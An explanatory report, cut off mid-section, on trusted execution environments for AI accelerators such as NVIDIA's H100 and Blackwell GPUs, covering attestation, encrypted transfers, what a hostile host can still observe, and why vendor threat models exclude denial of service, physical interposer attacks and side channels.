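# Side-channel and denial-of-service threats to trusted execution environments for AI accelerators

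## How a confidential accelerator works and what stays visible from outside

Confidential computing lets customers run software on somebody else's server without letting the server's owner read it. Encryption protects data on disks and networks, but a chip normally needs unencrypted data to compute on. Anyone who administers the machine can therefore copy a customer's prompts, a language model's weights and the model's answers out of memory. To prevent this, a trusted execution environment (TEE) uses hardware to isolate an area of a computer, so that the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter its contents. For years, TEEs covered little more than the main processor and its memory. NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, was the first commercial GPU to join one. A confidential accelerator is a GPU or other AI chip that works as part of a TEE. Microsoft Azure, IBM Cloud and CoreWeave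 are among the cloud companies adopting NVIDIA's version, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*.

A confidential accelerator protects the contents of a computation but much less of the traffic around them, and it does not guarantee that the computation will run.

### Parties and terms

A *tenant* is a customer whose workload runs on the server, and several tenants may share one server. The *operator* owns or runs the server and controls the *host*. The host is the server's own software, including the hypervisor, which creates virtual machines and divides the hardware among them.

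A *threat model* states which attackers and attacks a system should withstand. NVIDIA treats the host as hostile in its threat model. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) reconstructs the H100's confidential mode from patents, open driver code and its own measurements. The attacker it describes can control the boot firmware, the operating system and the hypervisor, tap and alter the traffic between processor and GPU, flash the GPU's firmware and pull the card out of its slot. Attacks that the threat model explicitly excludes are *out of scope*, chiefly denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks.

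*Denial of service* means preventing a workload from running or finishing; the attacker need not read its data. A *side channel* is an unintended signal, such as timing, from which an attacker can infer secrets. For example, an observer who cannot decrypt a message can still measure its length. One important signal is the *access pattern*, which is the order, addresses and sizes of memory accesses, but not the data accessed. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, separate microarchitectural side channels, which arise in parts of the chip such as caches, from physical ones such as power draw and electromagnetic emission. A *covert channel* uses the same kind of signal on purpose. A party with access to the secret sends it to a cooperating party where no permitted connection exists between them.

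### Before the first prompt

An NVIDIA GPU cannot form a TEE alone. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) specifies a CPU with Intel TDX or AMD SEV, preferably the stronger SEV-SNP version. These technologies create a *confidential virtual machine* (CVM), whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates from the host. Each CVM has its own temporary key, and a circuit in the memory controller encrypts data on the way to the memory modules.

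Devices stay outside that boundary by default. This works for disks and network cards, which only have to store or transmit ciphertext. A GPU has to compute on the data, so the boundary must extend to include it.

When an H100 boots in confidential mode, it sets aside most of its memory as the *Compute Protected Region* (CPR), which the host cannot reach. A firewall on PCIe, the bus that connects the processor to the GPU, enforces this and also hides most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading an H100's whole 16-megabyte register space four bytes at a time. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. With it on, only 1,042 fields (0.02%) did, and nearly all the others returned zero. NVIDIA has not documented what those 1,042 fields contain, so outsiders cannot judge how much they reveal.

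Confidential mode also blocks or restricts several tools that would make good side channels. It disables the performance counters and the JTAG debugging port, and it limits the server's management controller, a small separate computer for remote maintenance, to anonymous data on the card's health. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that on B200 GPUs from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, confidential mode also restricts fine-grained event timers and disables kernel profiling, both by design. A separate development mode re-enables the counters, and a GPU's attestation report shows when that mode is on.

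Next, NVIDIA's driver inside the CVM opens a session with firmware on the GPU to agree on keys, using a standard called SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model). They perform a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each side sends a public value and both compute the same secret, which an eavesdropper who sees both values cannot compute. Gu and colleagues traced 44 working keys derived from this master secret on the H100. Thirty-two belong to the eight logical copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU, with separate keys for each direction and for user and kernel software. The GPU's system processor, which manages the chip, has six, and so does its security processor, which handles attestation and secured commands.

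A shared key is worth little if the other end is a fake. *Attestation* is signed evidence from the hardware about its identity, firmware and configuration, and it works in four steps:

1. During manufacture NVIDIA burns a unique secret into each GPU. At boot the GPU mixes its secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs its reports.
2. A verifier in the CVM checks a chain of five certificates, which leads from that signing key to NVIDIA's root certificate, and asks an NVIDIA service whether it has revoked any of them.
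3. The verifier requests the report. It holds 64 records, each with a cryptographic hash of some measured component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting.
4. The verifier compares the hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for its driver and firmware releases. If they match, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state, and only then will it run programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's computing platform.

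The CVM needs its own attestation from Intel's or AMD's hardware because it holds the keys and all the data before the GPU receives anything. Together, the CVM and GPU reports show that genuine chips are running known software in the right mode, but not whether anyone is timing traffic on the bus.

### One prompt through an H100

The user's computer encrypts the prompt with TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic. In a sound deployment, only the tenant's software inside the confidential virtual machine (CVM) can decrypt it. The network card places the ciphertext in shared memory. The CVM then copies it into private memory, decrypts it and converts the text into tokens, the numbered word fragments that a language model processes.

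The GPU cannot read the CVM's private memory, so the CVM encrypts the tokens again, this time with a session key it shares with a copy engine. It writes the ciphertext to a *bounce buffer* (some papers call it a staging buffer), which is unprotected shared memory that carries encrypted data between the CVM and the GPU. The copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks it, decrypts it and writes the plaintext into the CPR.

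Gu and colleagues inferred part of this step because NVIDIA keeps the responsible driver's source code closed, but they did observe the driver collecting the copy-engine keys and using OpenSSL, a common encryption library. Asad and Grunseid looked more closely at transfers in the opposite direction, on a B200 with confidential mode on. While the GPU sent 8.25 GiB back to the CVM, their probe counted 17,505 decryption calls, which handled 8.44 GiB in total. The average of about 517 kilobytes per call matches the size of the bounce buffer.

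The GPU works on plaintext in the CPR, which lies in *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM) next to the compute chip inside the accelerator's package. A firewall protects the CPR. Once a compute engine has accessed the CPR, any attempt it makes to reach memory outside triggers a fault. Data leave through engines that encrypt them first. Leaving the memory unencrypted helps keep computation fast. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) ran large matrix multiplications on a Blackwell B300 under Intel TDX with confidential mode on and reached 0.998 of the normal rate, though a memory-bandwidth test fell to 0.912.

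A language model generates its answer token by token, so the GPU sends data back to the CVM many times per answer. The copy engine encrypts the new tokens and puts them in a bounce buffer, and the CVM decrypts them, turns them into text and sends them to the user over TLS. In one scheduling mode on Yin and Wang's B300, every generation step ended with a single copy of about 512 bytes. The link therefore carries transfers at regular intervals while the model generates its answer. When the tenant is finished, a reset destroys the session keys and wipes the GPU's memory before the next tenant arrives.

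### What AES-GCM hides

The cipher on this path is AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. It takes a secret key K and an initialization vector (IV), a 96-bit number that may be public but must never repeat under the same key. AES encrypts the IV joined to a running block number i, which yields a block of pseudo-random bits, and the cipher combines that block with a block of plaintext P by exclusive or (⊕) to give a block of ciphertext C:

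C_i = P_i ⊕ E_K(IV ‖ i)

Every message gets a new initialization vector (IV), which produces a new pseudo-random stream. Two identical prompts have unrelated ciphertexts, so a host that compares them cannot tell that the user repeated a question. If an IV repeated under the same key, both messages would use the same stream, and the exclusive or of the ciphertexts would equal that of the plaintexts. NVIDIA's software therefore replaces the key before the supply of IVs runs out.

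AES-GCM also lets the receiver detect whether the host has flipped bits in a message, which encryption alone would not do. The sender computes an authentication tag from the key, the IV, the ciphertext and any header fields it chooses to include. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two tags differ.

The changing IV also prevents the host from replaying old data as new. Each channel keeps one counter per direction, and the receiver uses its own count instead of a number in the message. If the host records message 7 and resends it later, the receiver's counter has already reached 8 or higher, so the tag doesn't match and decryption stops with an error. Message 8 also fails if the host deletes message 7, so the host can still break the channel at any time.

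Encryption does not hide the length of a message. A 512-byte ciphertext holds 512 bytes of plaintext, and the tag adds a fixed amount. Encryption also does not affect when a message travels, because the CVM sends it when the software has something to send. The destination is also partly visible. A copy engine needs an address to fetch from, so the host, which manages the shared memory and the bus, can tell which buffer and which GPU take part in a transfer. The final address inside the CPR is better hidden when the copy command itself is encrypted.

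Hiding message size and timing would require padding, dummy messages or a fixed schedule, all of which use extra bandwidth or add delay. Gu and colleagues found queue pointers and message headers in plaintext in shared memory, and they attribute this to older driver code that NVIDIA has to convert piece by piece.

### Several GPUs, and encryption in the link itself

The path above uses *pass-through* of a single GPU, in which the host assigns one whole physical GPU to one virtual machine. This also keeps other tenants off the chip. Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, with NVSwitch chips routing the traffic.

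| Configuration | GPUs in one protected unit | Processor to GPU | GPU to GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-GPU pass-through (Hopper, Blackwell) | 1 | AES-GCM through bounce buffers | None |
| Protected PCIe (Hopper) | 8 | AES-GCM through bounce buffers | NVLink, unencrypted |
| Multi-GPU mode (Blackwell) | Up to 8 | AES-GCM through bounce buffers | NVLink, encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72, a whole rack | Encrypted links (TDISP/IDE, NVLink-C2C) | NVLink, encrypted |

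Hopper's eight-GPU mode leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed. It gives all eight GPUs to a single CVM, so no other tenant shares the connection, but anyone who tapped the wiring could read plaintext. Blackwell encrypts NVLink, and on a B300 server several tenants can hold separate groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs behind the same switches. Yin and Wang ran two confidential tenants in this way, each with two GPUs, and each tenant saw only its own pair.

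That flexibility requires tenants to trust the host. The program that configures the switches runs there, and Yin and Wang found that a tenant's attestation covers neither this program nor the routing tables it writes. The host still decides where traffic goes, although encryption should keep misdirected traffic unreadable.

A different design eliminates bounce buffers. It uses TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol), which lets a CVM verify a device and then give the device access to the CVM's private memory, and IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption), which encrypts PCIe traffic in the link hardware. The processor, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support it. The design could make transfers faster. On the B300, confidential mode cut the speed of a sustained copy to the GPU from 55.5 to 11.3 gigabytes per second within one CUDA context. Gu and colleagues add that the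 design would help security because programmers would no longer have to decide item by item what to encrypt and risk missing something. Queue headers that are now in shared memory could also move into private memory. The size and timing of packets on the bus would still be visible.

TDISP/IDE was still mostly a plan on Hopper and Blackwell by mid-2026. NVIDIA's white paper describes it as an option for Blackwell in one passage and as a future feature in another. According to the driver version 590 release notes cited by Gu and colleagues, both generations supported only bounce buffers. Linux first supported PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, released in February 2026. Yin and Wang in May and Asad and Grunseid in June still measured bounce buffers on their Blackwell machines.

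NVIDIA's newest generation, Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors, which the company's product page describes as in full production. According to NVIDIA's technical account, the rack forms a single TEE by combining TDISP and IDE with encryption on NVLink and on NVLink-C2C, the direct connection between processor and GPU. Attestation covers the processors, GPUs and network cards. The link encryption should close the gap that Hopper left between GPUs. NVIDIA's account mentions no padding of messages or smoothing of their timing, so there is little reason to expect the rack to hide traffic patterns.

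Researchers have also built or proposed confidential accelerators outside NVIDIA's product range, for Graphcore's IPU, an AI processor, and for neural processing units (NPUs). Graviton, an earlier design, required changes to a GPU's command processor and could be tested only in emulation.

### What the host can observe

The following list covers one prompt on a single H100 in confidential mode, unless an entry names other hardware. The entries on commands, faults and memory wiping come from Gu and colleagues, who used an AMD SEV-SNP server with driver versions 550 and 570 and reported their findings to NVIDIA. The entries on the network and the processor follow from the fact that the host normally runs both.

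1. At start-up, the host sees which CVM receives which GPU, the signed firmware images on their way through unprotected memory, the few registers that stay readable, and the verifier's connections to NVIDIA's services. The session keys stay hidden.
2. When the prompt arrives, the host sees the sender's network address, the time, and the number and size of the encrypted packets.
3. While the CVM prepares the prompt, the host sees when it runs, on which processor cores, and how much memory it occupies. Shared processor hardware can add further signals.
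4. During the copy to the GPU, the host sees the bounce buffer's address, the ciphertext, and the direction, size and moment of each transfer. If the software moves memory pages back and forth between processor and GPU, each move appears as another encrypted copy.
5. When the driver sends management commands to the GPU's system processor, the host cannot read their contents. It can read the addresses of the queues, the read and write pointers, and each message's sequence number, element count, checksum and tag. An element count above one is often enough to infer the type of command.
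6. On the channel to the GPU's security processor, which sets up the encrypted command channels, the host sees the queue pointers, the signed but unencrypted set-up commands and the completion signals.
7. During computation, the host sees the intervals between copies, a pointer that advances whenever the GPU logs a memory fault, and general data on the card's health. The operator can also measure the server's power draw. The contents of the CPR and the performance counters are out of reach.
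8. In a server with several GPUs, the host knows which of them work together, and on the B300 it also sets the routes between them.
9. As the answer comes back, the host sees the small encrypted copies that accompany the generation steps, and from them the pace and approximate number of steps. It then sees the size and timing of the network packets that carry the answer to the user.
10. When the driver frees GPU memory, the host sees the wiping commands, which are signed but unencrypted, and the signals that report their completion.

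## Which attacks the published threat models leave out, and why

The host of a confidential H100 can see when a prompt arrives, how large each transfer is and how fast the answer comes back. The threat model determines whether this counts as a security flaw. Customers can expect a fix if the vendor promised to withstand an attack that succeeds, but the vendor may do nothing about an attack that is out of scope, and customers must then protect themselves or accept the risk.

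A Hopper or Blackwell system has two threat models, NVIDIA's and the CPU vendor's, because the GPU depends on a confidential virtual machine that runs on an Intel or AMD processor. Where the two models differ, the customer can rely only on the weaker guarantee.

### The threat models compared

The NVIDIA row in the table below follows the August 2025 white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur. The processor rows follow Intel's white paper on TDX, AMD's white paper introducing SEV-SNP (2020), and later advisories. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group within the Linux Foundation, covers TEEs in general.

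The last three rows are research designs. Graviton's row follows Wang and Oswald's summary. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2019) describes HETEE, which puts ordinary GPUs into a tamper-resistant box with a small trusted computer that runs their drivers. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes EnclaveX, which combines Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H200 and adds attestation of the individual application.

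"In" means the design aims to withstand the attack, and "out" means it does not. A dash means the threat model does not mention the attack.

| Threat model | Host software | Bus snooping | Microarchitectural side channels | Power and emissions | Opening the package | Denial of service by the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell | In | In | — (but performance counters disabled) | — | Out | Out |
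| Intel TDX | In | Partly in (white paper); out (2025 advisories) | Left to software in the CVM | — | — | Out |
| AMD SEV-SNP | In | Out while the machine runs | Out, with optional protection for branch prediction | — | — | Out |
| Consortium analysis | In | In | Shared between vendors and developers | Shared between vendors and developers | Out | Out |
| Graviton | In | In for PCIe | — | — | Assumed infeasible | — |
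| HETEE | In | Left to the tamper-resistant box | Mostly in | Out | Left to the tamper-resistant box | Out |
| EnclaveX | In | In | Out | Out | — | Out |

Every design treats host software as hostile, and every design that mentions denial of service by the host excludes it from the threat model. The designs disagree most about bus snooping. The Confidential Computing Consortium classifies bus snooping as a basic physical attack, along with plugging a malicious device into a port. It uses "sophisticated" only for attacks that need long-term or invasive access, such as scraping away a chip's layers or probing it with an electron microscope.

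One of NVIDIA's stated goals is to leak nothing to interposers on PCIe and DDR memory. An *interposer* is a device that an attacker places between a memory module or card and its socket to record or alter signals. But DDR modules hold the processor's memory, and NVIDIA leaves their encryption to the processor vendors, so it cannot meet this goal by itself. AMD, one of those vendors, excludes attacks on the DDR bus of a running machine. EnclaveX has the same problem because Schambach and colleagues assume an attacker who can probe memory but rely on Intel's memory encryption, and Intel places interposer attacks out of scope.

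AMD's white paper is the most explicit of the vendor documents. It rates 19 threats, of which SEV-SNP mitigates ten by default and four optionally. The other five are a hypervisor that refuses to run the CVM, manipulation of the memory bus during operation, and three side channels: cache probing, tracking a CVM's accesses through the page tables that map its memory, and fingerprinting programs through performance counters.

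Zhu and colleagues come closest to promising protection against side channels with their design, HETEE. Because the GPU drivers run inside the HETEE box, the constant exchange between driver and GPU never passes through the host. They say the host learns only a task's total computing time or the intervals between uploads of encrypted data, and they leave a thorough analysis of these leaks to later research.

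### What NVIDIA lists and what it restricts

Nertney and Mandakolathur list five kinds of attack as in scope: software attacks, basic physical attacks, software rollback, cryptographic attacks, and rollback or replay of data. They list two as out of scope, sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. Leaks through caches, memory accesses and timing appear on neither list.

The white paper's passage headed "Side-Channel Attacks" is mostly about access through a server's management controller, which has its own network connection. A technician who logs in to the controller can view the machine's screen, update firmware, switch the power and query the GPU. NVIDIA calls this access a "side channel", but the earlier edition, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), called it "sideband". The older term was clearer, because the controller gives direct access to the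 machine, whereas a side channel is a signal from which someone infers a secret. The JTAG debugging port also gives direct access, but confidential mode disables it. The controller can still read anonymous data on the card's health. The white paper does not define "health", so it is unclear whether this includes power readings, which can reveal something about a workload.

NVIDIA disables performance counters because an observer could use them as a side channel to infer what the GPU is doing. The development mode turns them back on and keeps the encryption and the bounce buffers, but a customer should not send it secret data.

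NVIDIA thus accepts that inference from a GPU's behaviour is a threat, and it removes the counters that would help an attacker do this, but an attacker can still measure time without them. The attack could be in scope if a host that times memory traffic counts as a software attacker. But NVIDIA's stated goal is to stop the host from reading or altering code and data, and timing does neither directly. The white paper is consistent with both interpretations, so a reported timing leak could be either a vulnerability that NVIDIA should fix or a limitation that it never promised to remove.

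The two lists did not change between July 2023 and August 2025. The Confidential Computing Consortium later published *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), with an NVIDIA architect as lead editor. It warns that confidential computing does not stop every physical attack and relies partly on the data centre's physical security, but it does not mention side channels. Customers who have only these documents should assume that they have been promised nothing about caches, memory accesses or timing.

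NVIDIA's explanation excludes fewer denial-of-service attacks than its list does. In the explanation, Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude only one availability attack, in which a malicious hypervisor cuts off a CVM, for example by removing its network access or disconnecting the GPU's power. They claim protection between tenants. NVIDIA also works with cloud companies so that a malicious customer cannot leave a GPU unusable for the next one. A host that cuts the power should gain no data, because the hypervisor cannot reach the keys and a GPU reset destroys them.

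### How Intel and AMD responded to published attacks

In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks that use interposers on the memory bus. Battering RAM redirects memory addresses to access protected data. WireTap passively records encrypted memory and matches ciphertexts to likely plaintexts, and TEE.fail extends this method to newer DDR5 memory.

AMD declined to mitigate Battering RAM or TEE.fail. Its September advisory, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), placed Battering RAM outside AMD's published threat model. A month later, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) excluded TEE.fail because "physical vector attacks are out of scope". Both advisories cite AMD's threat table from 2020. One row of the table covers offline analysis of memory modules, which SEV-SNP does mitigate, and another covers manipulation of the bus while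 the CVM is running. TEE.fail fits neither row well because its interposer only reads a running machine's memory, so AMD's exclusion became clearer after the attack.

Intel gave the more technical reason that its memory encryption method, AES-XTS, offers limited confidentiality and no integrity or replay protection against physical attackers (Intel, 2025). It therefore did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, for WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel traced this position to a 2021 publication about SGX, its older TEE, which protects parts of applications. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) left the out-of-scope statement unchanged.

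Customers could reasonably have thought from Intel's material on TDX that passive interposers, which capture memory contents, were in scope. In its white paper, Intel claims some defence against "capturing, modifying, relocating, splicing, and aliasing memory contents" on memory interfaces, though it limits the claim to some forms of physical attack and excludes replay. In an article for Intel, Kodalapura also lists protection against simple attacks "such as memory probing" as a TDX objective.

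These exclusions affect GPU customers too. SecurityWeek quotes the TEE.fail researchers as saying their attack also breaks NVIDIA's GPU attestation, because it relies on the CVM as its trust anchor.

The TDXRay study of 2026 presents software that lets a hostile host trace the memory accesses of a CVM under Intel TDX without an interposer. In an advisory also titled *TDXRay* (2026), Intel describes the method as "architecturally permitted observation of shared microarchitectural resources" and says that software inside the TEE can prevent the leak by following Intel's guidance on side channels. AMD reviewed the study for effects on its own processors. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) places all the techniques among "already known, documented, and out-of-scope behaviors" and recommends constant-time algorithms, whose running time does not depend on the secret.

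AMD's claim that it had documented the problem is fair, since its 2020 table lists both cache probing and page-table tracking as unmitigated. But the leak is just as serious for a customer who never read the table.

The vendors exclude three kinds of attacks: those the hardware cannot prevent, those that can be prevented only by spending more or by reducing speed or reliability, and those the vendors leave to the customer.

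### Impossible to prevent: the host can cut the power

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains why threat models leave out denial of service by the host: "Availability cannot be enforced against an adversary who controls the power switch." The host can also deny service without cutting the power, because it decides when a CVM runs and how much memory it gets. Intel excludes denial of service against Linux in a CVM for the same reason, and Google's security review of TDX 1.5 gives a similar explanation.

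Another reason to leave the host this power is that a cloud company must be able to stop a tenant who refuses to give up the processor. AMD guarantees that the hypervisor can always regain control and can terminate a CVM without the tenant's consent. The hypervisor can therefore also prevent a CVM from running at all.

An operator can always switch off its own machine, which seems to justify excluding complete shutdown by the operator from the threat model. Refuting this argument would require a workload that keeps running on a server after its operator has decided to stop it. It would be easier to show that the exclusion is too broad. The argument gives no reason to exclude attacks by other tenants or remote users, who can't switch off the machine. It also doesn't justify ignoring a host that delays selected operations to extract data or alter a result. Customers who need continuous service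 must get it from spare machines, several cloud providers or contracts.

### Preventable at a cost: physical attacks and stronger memory protection

#### The attack is too difficult or destroys the chip

AMD's 2020 white paper calls attacks on a live memory bus "very complex" and says they require substantial local access and resources. The argument is stronger for the HBM inside an accelerator's package. Wang and Oswald report that Graviton's designers considered it extremely difficult to breach the package and eavesdrop on the wiring between the GPU and its memory, even with physical access. If the attempt destroys the chip, the attacker also loses the data in its memory.

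The consortium aims to make an attack by the platform's owner no longer "economically or logically viable", not to provide absolute security. It adds that nation states and some academic institutions may weigh the costs differently. The relevant evidence for such claims is therefore how much money, time and skill an attack takes, compared with the value of the data.

For ordinary memory modules, that evidence now counts against the vendors' judgement that physical attacks are impractical. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment costs less than $50 for Battering RAM and about $1,000 for WireTap, including a logic analyser. An attacker still needs access to the server, but equipment cost is no longer much of a barrier. Asad and colleagues argue that these attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to leave physical attacks out of scope. The attacks do confirm that the hardware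 does not withstand them, but not that the vendors' judgement was right.

Because HBM has no socket, the price of a memory-socket interposer is a poor guide to the cost of attacking it. The argument for leaving out attacks on HBM would fail if someone read live data from inside a working accelerator with moderately priced equipment. It would also weaken if an attacker could extract a GPU's permanent attestation secret, even by destroying the chip, because the attacker could then try to pass off another device as the genuine GPU until NVIDIA revoked its certificate. Asad and colleagues report a similar attack on processors, in which researchers used firmware flaws to extract the root attestation seed from first-generation SEV-SNP parts and could then forge attestation reports.

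#### Full protection costs too much

Intel (2025), in a technical paper on memory protection, describes a stronger protection available as an optional mode on some Xeon processors. The mode stores a 28-bit authentication code with each line of memory. If an attacker alters the line, the code no longer matches, and Intel's design terminates the CVM when it tries to read the altered data. A random code would match about once in 268 million (2²⁸) attempts. The mode uses no extra memory bandwidth because the codes go into space that normally holds error-correction data, but this leaves the memory less able to correct errors and makes the server less reliable.

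Intel recommends this mode as additional protection against address-aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM, but it does not stop physical replay. The processor computes each code from the ciphertext, the address, some status bits and a secret key, but no version number, so an attacker can record a line with its code, later put both back at the same address, and pass the check. To detect the old data, the processor would have to keep trustworthy version numbers and update them as the memory changes. Wang and Oswald describe TNPU, a research design for neural processing units, which does this for whole tiles of data and stores the numbers in the processor's secure memory. Replay protection is possible, at least for accelerators that handle memory in large, regular blocks.

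Existing protection can slow a system considerably. Schambach and colleagues ran an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on an H200, first in an ordinary virtual machine and then under Intel TDX with the GPU's confidential mode on. With protection on, throughput was 62.8% lower at the smallest batch size and 35.0% lower at the largest. HETEE's prototype lost an average of 12.34% for inference and 9.87% for training, on older GPUs without a confidential mode. The workloads and hardware differ too much for a direct comparison, but HETEE's figures at least suggest that hiding more from the host doesn't have to make a system unusably slow.

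Vendors could support the argument about the drawbacks of defences by publishing how much a particular defence would slow the system, add to chip area or reduce reliability. Intel's technical paper mentions a drawback but does not quantify it, and the two companies' responses to TDXRay and the bus attacks contain no such figures.

Later products also provide evidence. AMD's *SNPeek* (February 2026), a response to another toolkit for tracing CVMs, classifies all of the toolkit's techniques as out of scope. The advisory then points to two features of AMD's newer Zen 5 processors. Ciphertext Hiding stops the host from viewing encrypted memory, and the other feature addresses performance-counter leaks, which AMD had marked as unmitigated in 2020. AMD has also patched a firmware flaw that requires physical access to exploit, although the attack is outside the threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware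 Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the patch as "defense-in-depth".

At least some of the exclusions on Asad and colleagues' out-of-scope list reflected what AMD had built so far, not a permanent limit. Their own primer describes how Ciphertext Hiding closed one side channel and how AMD's firmware now checks for aliased memory at boot. This contradicts their description of the listed items as "architectural exclusions rather than gaps to be closed in a future version".

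### Passed to the customer: side channels and physical security

#### The observation is architecturally permitted

Intel's phrase relies on a real distinction between what an instruction does and how long it takes. A processor's architecture specifies the instruction's effect but usually not its exact timing. Programs share caches because this makes good use of fast memory, and the host needs some control over a CVM's memory to run the CVM. A host that times a shared cache bypasses no access check and receives no data that the processor is specified to withhold, so on this view there is no malfunction to repair.

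This explains why Intel does not treat the leak as a hardware bug, but it is a weaker reason to leave the leak in place, since Intel decides what its architecture permits. The argument holds if the processor cannot hide the signal without giving up a function the host needs. A processor that hid the signal and still ran ordinary workloads at a reasonable speed would refute the argument.

Intel has already changed which attacks TDX defends against. TDX returns a fixed pattern when the host tries to read a CVM's private memory, so the host does not even get the ciphertext. In response to a 2024 paper on attacks that advance a CVM in small steps, Intel (2024) updated the TDX module against one technique. It left StumbleStepping, which reveals how many instructions the CVM has executed, outside the scope of its defences.

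AMD had an additional reason for excluding fingerprinting, in which the host tries to identify a program from its access patterns or performance counters. AMD argued in 2020 that the data are usually more sensitive than the code. In its example, a database's contents matter more than which version of the software is running. This argument is persuasive only if access patterns reveal the program and not the data. If a program looks up a different address for each word in a prompt, the addresses depend on the prompt. An experiment that recovers user data from such accesses would refute AMD's argument for that program.

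#### Software should avoid secret-dependent behaviour

The consortium illustrates the advice with elliptic-curve cryptography. A program multiplies a point P on a curve by a secret number n to get Q = nP. Anyone may know P and Q, because working back to n is infeasible. A simple method goes through n bit by bit. For a 0 it performs a doubling, and for a 1 a doubling followed by an addition. If n is 1101 in binary, the processor performs:

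double, add; double, add; double; double, add

An observer who can tell the operations apart, for example from the processor's power draw, can read every bit. Total running time reveals only how many bits are 1. For a 256-bit number with equally many ones and zeros, knowing that count shortens a brute-force search by a factor of only about 20. The developer can remove both signals by adding a dummy addition for each 0, so that every bit produces the same sequence of operations.

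The argument for giving developers this job is that they know which values are secret. They can protect a few sensitive operations, while hardware might have to slow everything down to hide the same information. The consortium, however, describes prevention as a responsibility shared by TEE vendors, third-party suppliers and application developers.

Cryptographic code should be easier to protect than most software because it is short and specialists have studied it for decades. But Intel noted in 2024 that the open-source cryptographic libraries used in the stepping attacks contained exploitable vulnerabilities. A language-model service has far more code, and part of NVIDIA's driver is closed source, so a tenant cannot inspect or rewrite everything that handles a prompt. The best evidence for the vendors' advice would be a complete service that hides its secret-dependent accesses, passes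 independent tests and still runs at an acceptable speed. Repeated leaks from widely used software whose developers had followed the advice would be evidence against it.

Some defences also depend on configuration. The PowerHooK attack uses the processor's own energy readings to extract secrets such as bytes of an encryption key. AMD responded that the attack needs access to the interface for those readings to work against SEV-SNP, and referred to a configuration that SEV-SNP supports.

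ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, considers confidential computing insufficient by itself to secure an entire system and warns that workloads need hardening against attacks from the host. It also says that deploying a complete solution takes deep expertise. Many customers may lack that expertise, and the advice to write careful software does little to protect them.

#### The data centre provides physical security

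In its October 2025 guidance, Intel tells customers to understand how the machines they trust are physically protected. During attestation, an operator can prove which machines it controls by identifying their certificates. A customer can then check that a CVM runs on one of a particular company's machines, but must still judge how well that company guards them.

Asad and colleagues point out that the company that houses the server usually also runs the hypervisor, so the customer must trust the company to house the server but not to run the hypervisor. This division of trust makes sense against an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor remotely, or an administrator who cannot enter the building. It is much less useful against the company itself or a government that can compel it to cooperate.

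In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The consortium's definition of a TEE supports him, since it includes the infrastructure owner and "anyone else with physical access to the hardware" as possible unauthorised parties. Relying on the data centre would be more justified if independent inspectors could verify that no one, including the operator's staff, can tamper with a running server unnoticed.

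### Does a GPU with one tenant leak anything?

NVIDIA's white paper states in a footnote on pass-through that the GPUs "are not shared among VMs." This is probably the best available reason for leaving cache and timing leaks off NVIDIA's lists, though NVIDIA does not present it as one. Many cache attacks need the attacker's code to run on the same chip as the victim's. If one CVM has the whole GPU, no other tenant can fill its caches or compete for its memory, and the firewall keeps the host out.

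The argument depends on each confidential GPU having only one tenant. In the 2023 edition, Nertney listed passing part of a GPU to a virtual machine among the confidential uses of the H100. The 2025 edition describes only whole GPUs. If NVIDIA later divides a confidential GPU between tenants, the argument will no longer apply to the caches and memory controllers they share.

A GPU assigned to a single tenant still shares a bus and a power supply with the rest of the server, and on some servers it shares NVLink switches with other tenants' GPUs. The tenant may also run a chatbot for thousands of people who do not trust one another, and whose prompts use the same GPU inside the same confidential VM. The argument that exclusive use prevents leaks would be sound if tests found no useful signal on any of these paths. One experiment that recovers a secret from outside a GPU in pass-through, with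 confidential mode on, would show that exclusive use does not prevent every leak.

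## What memory addresses reveal when the data are encrypted

Giving one tenant the whole GPU keeps other tenants out of its memory, but it doesn't stop someone from monitoring the wires between the chip and that memory. On NVIDIA's H100 those wires run inside the sealed package, but many other accelerators use separate memory chips on the same board. Anyone who taps the wires to those chips can copy the entire model if the data are unencrypted, as Zuo, Hua and colleagues (2021) point out in *SEALing Neural Network Models in Encrypted Deep Learning Accelerators*. Encryption prevents the copying, but an attacker can still see which addresses the accelerator reads and writes.

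### Why encryption leaves the addresses readable

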